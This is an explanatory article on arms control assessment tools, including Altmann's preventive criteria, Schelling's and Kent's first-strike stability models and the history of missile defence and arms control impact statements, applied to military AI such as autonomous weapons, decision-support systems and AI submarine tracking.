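# Assessing military AI with arms control tools: stability tests, legal reviews and verification

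## What arms control assessment asks of a new weapon

Arms control is agreement between states, including hostile ones, to regulate their own armed forces. An agreement can cover the number and type of weapons a state holds, where it keeps them and how quickly it can fire them. Before governments can negotiate over a new weapon, someone has to work out what it would do. Scientists, lawyers and strategists have been developing tools for this since the late 1950s. Different tools help assess whether a weapon makes war more likely, whether soldiers can use it within the laws of war, and whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit. Most were developed for missiles, nuclear warheads and poison gas. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, systems that advise commanders, and command and warning networks. Military AI is the common name for all these uses.

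### Three aims that can conflict

Until the mid-1950s, diplomats mostly spoke of disarmament, meaning the reduction or abolition of weapons. After years of talks produced nothing tangible, a group of academics in the United States and Britain turned to more modest goals (Larsen 2009, *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*). Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Hedley Bull, in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), also wanted to prevent war and free the money spent on arms. His third aim was to end preparation for war, which he considered morally wrong, rather than to limit the damage war does.

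Avoiding war can conflict with the other aims. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, started from the idea that neither side will attack if the other is sure to keep a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Protecting such a force costs money, so Schelling pointed out that arms control on these lines might raise military spending. It might also mean keeping the crueller weapon. Accurate missiles give a reason to strike first because they can destroy the enemy's missiles, whereas missiles that can hit only cities do not. He saw the same difficulty in a ban on "dirty" bombs, which spread heavy radioactive fallout. The ban seems humane but might weaken deterrence, because fallout works too slowly to help an attacker much and serves mainly to punish one.

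Even when the only aim is to avoid war, reducing the risk of one kind of war can raise the risk of another. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), cites a passage in which Schelling and Halperin concede that if states hold back from local wars because they fear escalation to total war, an agreement that makes total war less likely may make local wars more likely. They thought such an agreement could still be worthwhile.

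Most analysts rank the aims of arms control and put avoiding war first. Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of nuclear strategy, dissented in 1976. As Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center summarises it, Brodie argued that war between the superpowers was extremely improbable, that arms control could do little to change that, and that saving money was the most realistic aim. This argument depends on Brodie's estimate of how safe the American and Soviet forces of 1976 had made the world, so it doesn't help in assessing a technology that might upset such a balance.

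### The security dilemma and the need for consent

A government can license a dangerous technology, inspect factories and jail offenders, but no authority above states can do the same for their weapons. Each state therefore arms itself against possible attack, and its neighbours, who cannot be certain that the arms are for defence, feel less safe and arm in turn. All of them end up less secure, even though security may be all they want. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Larsen adds that states tend to interpret news of a rival's military programme in the worst light, which speeds up the process.

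Specialists use three terms for stability between rivals. *Arms-race stability* means that neither side has much incentive to build more or better weapons in response to the other. *Crisis stability* means that neither has much incentive to strike first in a crisis. *Strategic stability* covers both. Schelling illustrates a crisis without stability with an example reprinted in the online course chapter *Theoretical foundations*, in which a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

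Rivals can limit their arms together, but since nobody can force them to, each must expect to be safer with the limit than without it. Schelling argued that this requires a common interest but no trust. If both sides fear a surprise attack, each can gain by giving up some of its ability to launch one, provided the other does the same. They don't always need a treaty either. When Schelling wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a signed agreement. Each presumably knew that the other would start again if it did.

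Agreeing to arms control still has drawbacks for states. Checking compliance means letting outsiders see what armies prefer to hide, and any limit conflicts with the wish to win a war if one breaks out. States also bargain for advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, gives the example of the naval agreements between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain imposed on Japan a ratio of six to their ten in naval strength. Japan later cheated. A government may therefore see a limit that looks neutral to a scientist as a rival's attempt to preserve a lead.

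### Altmann's four steps

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann has worked for decades on a method for judging military technologies early, while states can still agree to do without them. Limits that states adopt before their armed forces field a weapon are called preventive arms control. The idea came out of Cold War experience. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) recalls that the hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the missile with several warheads each made the military situation more dangerous, and that states found it very hard to agree on reductions once these weapons were deployed.

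Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, describes the method in four steps.

1. Scientists and engineers analyse the technology. They establish its properties, how its effect would spread and what it would do to a target.
2. They then look at military use: the probable targets, unusual ways of using the weapon, and the harm it might do to people and things nearby.
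3. They judge the results against a fixed set of criteria.
4. If the weapon fails on even one criterion, they design possible limits, work out how states could verify them (collect and judge evidence that the others comply), and decide how far the limits would have to reach into civilian uses.

Ideally governments would then pick up the proposal and negotiate, preferably a binding treaty.

Altmann's 2026 article presents the criteria as a series of questions. His 2005 study contains the fullest list, which has ten criteria in three groups and comes from the peace researchers Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling.

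| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Arms control and international law | No danger to existing or planned arms control treaties; respect for international humanitarian law; no use for weapons of mass destruction |
| Stability | No destabilising of the military situation; no technological arms race; no spread of the technology to more states or groups |
| People, environment and society | No danger to people, mainly in peacetime; none to the environment; none to social and political systems; none to infrastructure |

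International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and includes duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to examine new weapons for consistency with this law. International humanitarian law and the destabilising of the military situation are two of the ten entries in the table. A weapon that every army could use lawfully may still fail the assessment because it gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. A stable military balance may also depend on weapons whose use would be an atrocity.

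One property can receive opposite ratings under different criteria. Altmann wrote in 2005 that more precise targeting allows smaller warheads and spares bystanders, which favours a weapon under humanitarian law, but also improves the prospects of a surprise attack, which counts against it under stability. The method has no weights for combining such ratings, and Altmann admitted that some arbitrariness in assigning them is unavoidable. The criteria do not produce an overall score, because failing any one of them is enough to trigger the design of limits.

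A hypersonic cruise missile is a fairly simple example of the method, with figures from Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*. The technical analysis starts with its air-breathing engine, which drives it at 1.7 to 2.7 kilometres a second, five to eight times the speed of sound. It covers 1,500 kilometres in 9 to 15 minutes, where an ordinary cruise missile needs 80. Given that speed, its likely use is a surprise attack, particularly on nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. The missile plainly fails the stability criterion, because the defender has only minutes to find out whether an alarm is real and the missile may carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It also feeds an arms race. China has tested hypersonic gliders since 2014, the United States began new programmes in 2016, and Russia fielded hypersonic missiles in 2018 and 2019. Humanitarian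 law raises no special objection to the speed itself, since lawfulness here depends on the warhead and the target. The last step is to consider limits. Researchers have proposed a ban on tests, which is sensible because an army will hardly rely on a missile it has never flown. States did not adopt one in time, so a limit today would require them to withdraw missiles they already have, a situation preventive arms control is meant to avoid.

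The approach has a mixed record. Altmann finds preventive elements in the nuclear test bans, the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons and the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. He also concedes that these agreements did little to slow the general race for better weapons, during or after the Cold War. In 2020 he explained that states under threat cared more about their own strength than about organising security jointly.

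Scholars also doubt the theory, mainly its stability criteria. Maurer reports that a number of them reject the division of weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones, or doubt that a state can tell which kind its rival has deployed. Jervis thought the focus on first-strike incentives too mechanical. He argued that states mostly fight over territory, power or ideology, and he found it hard to name even one war that both sides would have called off straight after it began. He still kept the concept of crisis stability. Where war would be ruinous for everyone, he could hardly see how it would start unless someone believed it inevitable and thought it better to go first, which is the case the stability criteria address.

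Assessments also go out of date. Schelling warned that a satellite that looks like a friendly source of warning one year may look like an attacker's targeting aid the next. In his 2005 study, Altmann judged that for at least a decade no machine would be able to tell a soldier from a civilian, or recognise a soldier trying to surrender, as well as a human can. That decade ended in 2015, so anyone who now applies the humanitarian law criterion to an armed robot has to make the technical judgement again.

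### Three kinds of military AI

Altmann's method starts with a technology whose properties an engineer can describe. "Military AI" is too broad for that because it covers everything from spare-parts logistics to missile guidance. Three kinds of military AI matter most for arms control.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the usual definition in the diplomatic talks, as reported in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Israel's Harpy is a simple and long-established example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar and then dives on the radar. Newer designs aim at targets much harder to recognise than a radar signal.

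A *decision-support system* analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. The US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data to mark possible targets for an officer to accept or reject. NATO bought a version in 2025.

The remaining kind is AI in nuclear command and warning. It could help detect a missile launch, identify the type of attack and prepare a response. Governments publish little about such work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help inform nuclear decisions but must never make them. Altmann's 2020 assessment leaves open whether AI would lower the risk of accidental nuclear war by providing better information, or raise it.

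The tools of arms control apply differently to these three kinds. A government can put an autonomous weapon through a legal review, and an inspector can look at it, but the inspector cannot see from outside the software that makes it autonomous. Decision-support software runs on an army's internal networks and does not fire anything itself, so a lawyer must first settle whether it counts as a means or method of warfare at all. For nuclear command, the stability question comes first, because an error could start the war that arms control exists to prevent. Nuclear command systems are also among the most secret that a state owns. The boundaries between the three kinds can shift too. Altmann expected that AI might move from supporting decisions to making them, and this has already partly happened when an officer approves every recommendation within seconds.

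Diplomacy is similarly divided, and autonomous weapons have received more attention. States have discussed them for more than a decade, chiefly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), while the UN General Assembly has started separate discussions of other military AI. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. Only 31 replied to a similar request about other military AI in 2025. Bruun and colleagues infer from this that governments have thought less about those other uses. Assessors therefore still need to establish which of the older tools apply to each kind of military AI and what changes they need.

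## How the effect of a weapon on stability is measured

Analysts judge whether a weapon harms crisis stability either by calculating what each side would lose if it struck first and if it struck second, or by reasoning through how a rival would respond to the weapon. Both approaches draw heavily on a paper Schelling wrote in early 1958, when governments had begun to worry that bombers taking off in error might start a war.

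### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

By late 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was keeping up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. An attacker could no longer catch them all on the ground, but crews now had to respond to warnings that might be false. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a news report that American bombers had taken off because meteorites or birds had shown up on radar. If Soviet bombers took off as well, he said, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the war had begun. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) reconstructs how Schelling modeled this danger mathematically.

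In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war, as the householder and burglar in his example might. He began with a simple game in which each side either attacks or holds back. Both do best if neither attacks, but if there is a war, it is better to have struck first. Schelling gave each side some probability of attacking against its own better judgement and looked for a spiral in which each probability gradually raised the other. He didn't find one. If both probabilities started below certain critical values, neither side chose to attack, and if either started above its critical value, both attacked at once.

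He then tried a model based on warning systems. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, so a side that makes its system more sensitive becomes more likely to attack by mistake. In the model, each side observes how likely the other is to attack and adjusts its own system to minimize its expected losses. When one side becomes more likely to attack, the other makes its system more sensitive and so becomes more likely to attack too.

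Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react. If B₁ and B₂ are their probabilities of attacking by mistake, Schelling's condition for a stable balance is

(dB₁/dB₂) × (dB₂/dB₁) < 1

Each term is the amount by which one side's probability changes when the other's rises slightly. Suppose each side responds to a rise of one percentage point with a rise of half a point. The product is 0.25, and a mishap that adds one point to one side's probability eventually raises it by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 points. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point, the product is 0.81 and the same mishap adds more than five points. If each responds with more than a full point, the two probabilities never settle and keep rising towards certain war.

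Strategists soon tied this idea of stability to weapons that can survive an attack. The owner of such weapons can wait to see whether an alarm is real, so it need not react strongly. According to Wilson, this link did not come from Schelling's model. Schelling, an economist by training, took his mathematics from models of national income that he had worked on in the 1940s. Albert Wohlstetter and other strategists then used the word "stability" to justify plans for protecting nuclear forces that they had drawn up years earlier. This history suggests how easily an analyst can call a favoured weapon stabilising, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong. An explicit calculation at least shows the assumptions behind such a judgement.

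### An index of first-strike stability

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, developed such a calculation at RAND, the research organisation that had published Schelling's paper. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) set out the approach, and Kent and Thaler turned it into a single index the following year. Kent explains the reasoning in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

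Analysts of deterrence had usually compared what the Soviet Union would lose by starting a nuclear war with what it would lose by leaving things as they were. The United States could destroy most of what Soviet leaders valued with a fairly small number of weapons, so starting a war always meant the greater loss. Kent considered this the wrong comparison for a crisis. A government that expects an attack compares striking now with waiting and perhaps being struck first. The expected loss from waiting is therefore the loss from going second multiplied by the probability that the enemy attacks.

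To put a number on these costs, Kent used the formula

C = D(self) + λ × [1 − D(enemy)]

D is the share of a country's "value" that the war destroys, where value covers the population, the industries that support a war, the forces for fighting abroad and the national leadership. The bracket contains the damage that a side fails to inflict on its enemy. Kent set the weight λ at 0.3 because he assumed that governments care more about limiting damage to themselves than about inflicting it. The cost is zero only for a side that escapes all damage and destroys everything the enemy values. It is never negative, so in this model neither side can be better off after a nuclear war than at peace.

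The index divides each side's cost of striking first (C₁) by its cost of striking second (C₂) and multiplies the two ratios:

Index = (C₁/C₂ for side A) × (C₁/C₂ for side B)

A value of 1 means that neither side gains anything by going first. A value of 0 means that at least one side could avoid all cost by doing so. Here is an illustrative case with two identical rivals:

| | Damage to self | Damage to enemy | Cost |
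|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.83 |
| Striking second | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.96 |

Each side's ratio is 0.83/0.96, or about 0.86, and squaring the unrounded figure gives an index of 0.75.

Under Kent's definition of the cost of waiting, striking first has a lower cost than waiting only if a government puts the probability of an enemy attack above its own ratio, C₁/C₂. In the example, it would have to be more than 86 percent sure that an attack was coming. With a ratio of 0.5, it would only have to think an attack more likely than not. The higher the ratio, the more a government can fear an attack before it has a reason to strike first.

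Estimating the damage is the hard part. Kent's team assumed that an attacker would first strike the targets where each weapon used would destroy the most enemy weapons. The attacker would start with submarines in port, then strike bombers on the ground and missiles in hardened silos, and finally the wide areas where submarines patrol or bombers have already taken off. At each stage, the team calculated how many weapons both sides had left. They then converted the remaining weapons into damage, with each additional warhead adding less because the first ones go to the most valuable targets. The team estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

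Kent and colleagues applied the method to the forces of the late 1980s and found that neither superpower appeared to have much to gain from a first strike. They also found that reducing the number of weapons did little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more. They recommended combining reductions with better basing.

Schelling showed in *The strategy of conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, how fewer missiles can mean less stability. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 400 missiles, the attacker must fire two at each, or 800 in all, to leave it with 100. If it has 200, the attacker needs only 200. Neither side can therefore disarm the other when both have 400 missiles, but either can come very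 close to doing so after an agreement that halves both arsenals.

Kent also found, contrary to common opinion, that sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert early in a crisis improved first-strike stability, because it left the enemy fewer weapons to destroy. In Schelling's warning model, the same steps reduce stability, because forces on high alert are more likely to attack by mistake. The results differ because the index counts only surviving weapons and the damage they can do. Kent accepted this limit. He used "crisis stability" for a broader problem that included stress, ambiguous information and misjudged intentions, and he did not believe that anyone could quantify it. Many of the effects of military AI would also be part of this broader problem. Kent preferred forces that are safe from attack every day without a special order, which satisfy both his test and Schelling's.

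The formula has weak points. In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the physicist Gregory Canavan (2001) noted that it adds together damage borne by different countries. The main justification he offered was that the results look plausible and don't depend too heavily on λ. In the example above, the index falls from 0.79 to 0.67 as λ goes from 0 to 1, so the choice matters, although two forces will often rank in the same order whichever λ is used for both. Multiplying the ratios also hides which side has the incentive to strike first, because an index of 0.5 can describe two moderately tempted rivals, or one that is strongly tempted and one that isn't tempted at all. Kent normally used the index to compare alternative forces and didn't claim that it measured absolute stability.

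Even a low index need not lead to war. Canavan built a game in which neither side knows which of them will get the chance to strike first. His model is harsher than Kent's because it also treats peace as costly for a hostile state, which forgoes the damage it would like to do. In one of his cases, striking first costs 0.33, doing nothing 0.38 and striking second 0.74, and the corresponding index is only about 0.2. Because striking second is so much worse than peace, a side would still have to be at least 88 percent sure of striking first for the attempt to have a lower expected cost than doing nothing. Uncertainty therefore discourages attack in this case, although it feeds the spiral in Schelling's model.

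### Multiple warheads and missile defence before 1972

Canavan's calculations also show how a single design decision can change the index. He gave two rivals 500 vulnerable missiles each, plus 250 survivable ones with two warheads apiece, and increased the number of warheads on the vulnerable missiles. With one warhead on each vulnerable missile, an attacker could spare only about 0.6 warheads for each vulnerable enemy missile, and roughly half of those missiles would survive. With three, the attacker could spare about 1.7, and fewer than a tenth would survive. The cost of striking first fell while the cost of striking second rose, and the index dropped to about 0.4.

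A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each with its own target, so it can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. It is also an attractive target, because one incoming warhead can destroy all the warheads it carries. By mid-1983, according to figures in the RAND memoir, the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles, which arms control rules counted as carrying ten warheads each. That was enough to aim three warheads at each of the roughly 1,000 American Minuteman missiles.

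Some scientists had seen the danger well before then, without using an index. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* why anti-missile systems could not protect a country from nuclear attack. They expected such systems to lead both superpowers to add offensive missiles. At about the same time, Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, argued that multiple warheads were inseparable from missile defence because they were an obvious way to overwhelm it. Altmann recounts York's view that the United States was steadily gaining military power but losing security, and that the same was happening in the Soviet Union.

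Kent had reached a similar conclusion inside the Pentagon. In a 1964 study he examined everything that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from fallout shelters to interceptor missiles. He found that the Soviet Union could overcome any investment in these defenses with a larger attack, which would cost less than the defenses.

The argument about stability differs slightly from the argument about cost. A defence that would collapse under a full attack may still cope with retaliation from an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles, so it is most useful to the side that strikes first. If both rivals in the earlier example build such a defence, a side that strikes second suffers damage of 0.85 instead of 0.90, while a side that strikes first suffers 0.50 instead of 0.80. The costs become 0.55 for striking first and 1.00 for striking second, and the index drops from 0.75 to 0.30.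 In this example, limiting damage conflicts with preventing war. A war would do less damage whoever started it, but a government would need to be only about 55 percent sure of an enemy attack, instead of 86 percent, before striking first had the lower expected cost.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted part of the scientists' case in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. A separate interim agreement set moderate limits on offensive missile launchers. Neither agreement stopped the spread of multiple warheads, which the United States had begun to deploy in 1970, even though the treaty tightly limited the defences that had been the main argument for them. Altmann credits the scientists with partial success, and says only that their arguments "played a role"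 in the agreements.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included research on lasers and other beam weapons in space. Supporters preferred a defence under American control to a peace that depended on Soviet restraint, and many also expected it to make the nuclear balance more stable. Kent considered such blanket claims wrong, and much of his work on the index responded to them.

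Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser and one of the negotiators of the ABM Treaty, proposed a test for new defences in February 1985. A defence had to be survivable, because a vulnerable one would invite a first strike and so weaken crisis stability. It also had to be cheaper to add to than to overcome, because otherwise the other side would build more missiles, weakening arms-race stability. The Reagan administration adopted these criteria as policy. An engineer can investigate both before anyone deploys the system, without guessing the enemy's intentions.

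In a large 1987 study of beam weapons, the American Physical Society estimated that crucial components needed to improve by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Weapons in space would also threaten satellites, including other space weapons. This was a serious problem under the survivability criterion, because two such systems in orbit could attack each other, and the one that fired first would have the advantage. The physicists thought that even an informed decision about the weapons' effectiveness and survivability would take at least another decade of intensive research, but they did not declare the weapons impossible.

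Altmann counts this study among the important reasons the United States later turned away from beam weapons and full nationwide protection, along with reports by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and the disappointing experience of SDI research. The Soviet Union was collapsing in the same years, so the influence of the studies is hard to isolate.

SDI also tested how well a treaty can cover technology that does not yet exist. The ABM Treaty defined a missile defence by its function, as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. It banned developing, testing and deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Under an agreed statement, if either side created systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the two governments would discuss specific limits on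 them.

For thirteen years the American government read these provisions together as allowing research on laser weapons but not testing them in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, under which the ban on development and testing covered only the types of component known in 1972. It argued that the statement on other physical principles would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered lasers. Opponents, including most of the treaty's American negotiators, replied that the word "currently" showed that the list was only an example. In practice the administration kept SDI within the older reading, which the Clinton administration formally restored in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002. The drafters had anticipated the technology fairly well, but a separate sentence about future inventions gave a later government grounds to argue that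 the main rule didn't cover those inventions.

Calculations with the index mostly supported the critics of missile defence. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide defences generally weakened first-strike stability when they competed with the other side's missiles. A small system might be harmless if it could stop only an accidental launch, an unauthorised attack or a few missiles from a third country, but the first planned phase of American deployment appeared to exceed that limit. Kent and Thaler added that moving to a world dominated by defence would require both sides to keep effective bombers, which can retaliate even where a defence stops missiles.

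The same weapon can be stabilising or destabilising depending on how many countries the analyst includes. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) added Britain, France, China and possible new nuclear states to the calculation and considered every coalition that might attack. They found that small to medium defences in the United States and Russia increased overall stability. These defences gave the two large powers more reason to strike first and the smaller powers less, and the second effect was greater.

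The dispute returned in 2025, when President Donald Trump revived the goal of defending the whole United States against every kind of missile. The apparent success of Israel's defences against Iranian attacks in 2024 encouraged him. Independent experts cited by Altmann put Israel's interception rate at 80 to 85 percent. Those missiles carried conventional warheads. At the same rate, 150 to 200 warheads would still get through in an attack with 1,000 nuclear warheads. Trump's order also promised to guarantee America's second-strike force. Altmann points out that Russia and China will try just as hard to preserve theirs, so he doubs that one side can have both protection and an assured ability to retaliate while denying them to the others.

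### Assessment as a legal duty

The assessments of SDI came mostly from outside experts, after the president had announced the programme. A decade earlier, Congress had tried to make the government itself assess weapons in advance. In 1974 a House subcommittee reviewed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the body that advised the president on arms control, and concluded that it had lost influence. A law of November 1975 then required an arms control impact statement with budget requests for three kinds of programme:

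- nuclear weapons and the vehicles and facilities for delivering them;
- other military programmes costing more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year;
- any other weapons system or technology that the National Security Council, on the agency's advice, expected to have a significant impact on arms control.

The results were poor. Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, examined the first two years in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (1977). In the first year, the government submitted statements on only 16 of about 70 programmes that appeared to qualify. Most were no longer than a paragraph and emphasised the weapon's advantages. They reached Congress in August 1976, after it had authorised the defence budget. The next year the government submitted 26 statements, still only a few paragraphs each, and a list of 76 other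 programmes that it said had no impact worth discussing. Congress's research service thought about half of those 76 needed a statement.

Cost was a bad way to select programmes, because the thresholds covered routine ammunition purchases but could miss a cheap chemical or biological weapon. The agencies also had no common method. They agreed only to consider a programme's effect on international negotiations, its consistency with government policy and its compliance with existing agreements. None of these criteria directly addresses whether a weapon makes a first strike more attractive. The arms control agency had written better questions about crisis stability, warning and ease of verification, but it never formally adopted them. The Defense Department also insisted that "negotiations" meant talks already under way, so a statement did not have to address a weapon that would make a future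 treaty impossible.

A conflict of interest lay behind these disputes. In the first year, the departments that wanted the weapons drafted the statements, and their officials feared that critics would use whatever they disclosed. "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot," one official told the auditors. The arms control agency depended on the same departments for information and was reluctant to challenge them. Some of its staff thought the law had even reduced their access. Defence officials who used to answer questions by telephone now wanted a meeting, and sometimes let analysts read a document but not take notes. Having the agency write the statements would not have solved everything. Staats compared ten of the agency's internal analyses with the published statements and found that the internal ones contained more information but not much more analysis.

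The departments disagreed most sharply over civilian technology and early research. The law referred to "weapons systems or technology". The Defense Department took this to mean weapons technology, while the arms control agency thought it included civilian work such as the breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as well as power. The Justice Department concluded in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)* (February 1978) that the law applied only to programmes with a military purpose. Six months later, Congress changed the wording to "technology with potential military application or weapons systems" in *Public Law 95-338* (1978).

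The departments wanted to exempt early research ideas that had no application yet. The arms control agency wanted to raise concerns while they could still influence a design. Staats largely agreed with the agency, because harmful features are harder to remove once engineers have settled the design. *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978), a follow-up GAO audit, counted 300 budget items that met the legal criteria, 24 of them for conceptual research. The government's statements that year covered only about half of the 300.

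The requirement lasted another sixteen years, until Congress repealed it in an act that the U.S. Code dates to 30 April 1994. In *Un-Repeal*, the law professor David Koplow calls the statements a "conspicuous failure" that took up a great deal of official time and hardly ever changed a decision. He contrasts them with environmental impact statements, which Congress had used as a model and governments around the world have copied. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, the arms control law barred courts from enforcing its requirements. This is one likely reason for the difference, since citizens could sue, and often did, when an agency neglected an environmental statement.

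Koplow nevertheless wants to revive the arms control statements in a modified form. He argues that they could make the government study major weapons more systematically and give Congress and the public timely information. The record of the 1970s partly supports this view, since the statements failed largely because of who wrote them, when they arrived and how little they had to contain. A new law could change all of that, though it would still have to overcome defence departments' reluctance to supply arguments against their own programmes. Part of the old law remains in force in the U.S. Code's section *Arms control information*, which requires agencies to give the secretary of state details of programmes that may significantly affect arms control, including "technology with potential military application", but no longer requires anyone to assess those programmes.

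## What the stability test shows about military AI

Nobody has measured how military AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. Analysts therefore reason from the properties of the technology, as Garwin and Bethe did with missile defence in 1968. They have described ways AI could give a nuclear power more reason to strike first, start a war by mistake or speed up an arms race, as well as ways it could make nuclear forces safer. Kent's index can quantify only some of these effects.

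### Finding hidden missiles

*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways to protect a second-strike force. A state can hide its weapons, keep them moving, put them in hardened silos, build more than an enemy can hit, or loosen the rules for launching them, for example by delegating authority to lower-ranking officers. Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles depend on hiding and moving, so they lose their protection if an enemy can track them continuously.

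AI could help an enemy do this because part of the difficulty is the volume of data. Satellites photograph far more ground than analysts can study. Underwater microphones pick up the faint noise of a submarine's machinery along with the sounds of ships, waves and whales. Pattern-recognition software can search all of this data and combine doubtful sightings from different sensors.

The effect on the index depends on how much retaliation such tracking would prevent. In the earlier example of two identical rivals, the attacker suffered damage of 0.80 because many of its enemy's weapons survived the first strike. Suppose AI tracking lets the attacker destroy enough of those weapons to cut its own damage to 0.40, while its enemy still suffers 0.90.

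| | Cost of striking first | Cost of striking second | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has tracking | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Both sides have tracking | 0.43 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Only side A has it: A's position | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Only side A has it: B's position | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

If both sides have tracking, striking first brings a loss of 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.43. Striking second brings a loss of 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 1.08, because the victim can do less damage in return. Striking first would then have the lower expected loss once a government was more than 40 percent sure of an enemy attack, instead of 86 percent.

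If only side A has tracking, side B also gains a reason to strike first, although its own weapons are no better. B's threshold drops from 86 to 77 percent because waiting is now worse for B, which could hardly retaliate if A attacked. The drop depends on Kent's weight λ, which measures how much a government minds failing to hurt its enemy, and would disappear if λ were zero.

The numbers are illustrative, and the 0.40 is an assumption. Analysts disagree widely about how far AI could reduce retaliation, especially at sea. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI, and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and it did so gradually. If a gain of this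 kind cut the first striker's damage from 0.80 to 0.75 for both sides, the index would fall from 0.75 to 0.64. Stability would still decline, but a government would need to be 80 percent sure of an attack before it had a reason to strike first.

Chinese defence scientists have published a far more dramatic estimate, that AI could soon make it nearly impossible for submarines to escape, leaving them a 5 percent chance of survival, according to Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the announcement was psychological warfare. Even if the figure is correct, it would not make a first strike safe. If a country had ten submarines at sea and an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the other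 40 percent of cases, at least one submarine would survive, possibly with dozens of warheads. In testimony on China's undersea programmes, Horowitz (2026) judged that China wanted to challenge American power under the sea but did not yet have the capacity.

A forecast covering decades is harder to defend than a judgement about today's sensors, because AI is also speeding up research. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* puts a possible change in the mid-2030s. Submarines adapt more slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipyards began building in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. The class is due to serve until late in the century, so its designers must guess what sensors an enemy will have decades from now. Physical limits will remain even if research speeds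 up, because no algorithm can recover a submarine's noise if it never reaches the microphone. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI-assisted research will produce new kinds of sensor, since better software for the old ones seems unlikely to be enough.

Sanchez's conclusion about submarines does not extend to land-based missiles on truck-mounted launchers, which satellites can see whenever they are in the open. Russia, China and North Korea rely on such launchers much more than the United States, Britain and France do. Even if all sides had equally good tracking software, it could therefore hurt some countries more than others and produce something like the one-sided case in the table.

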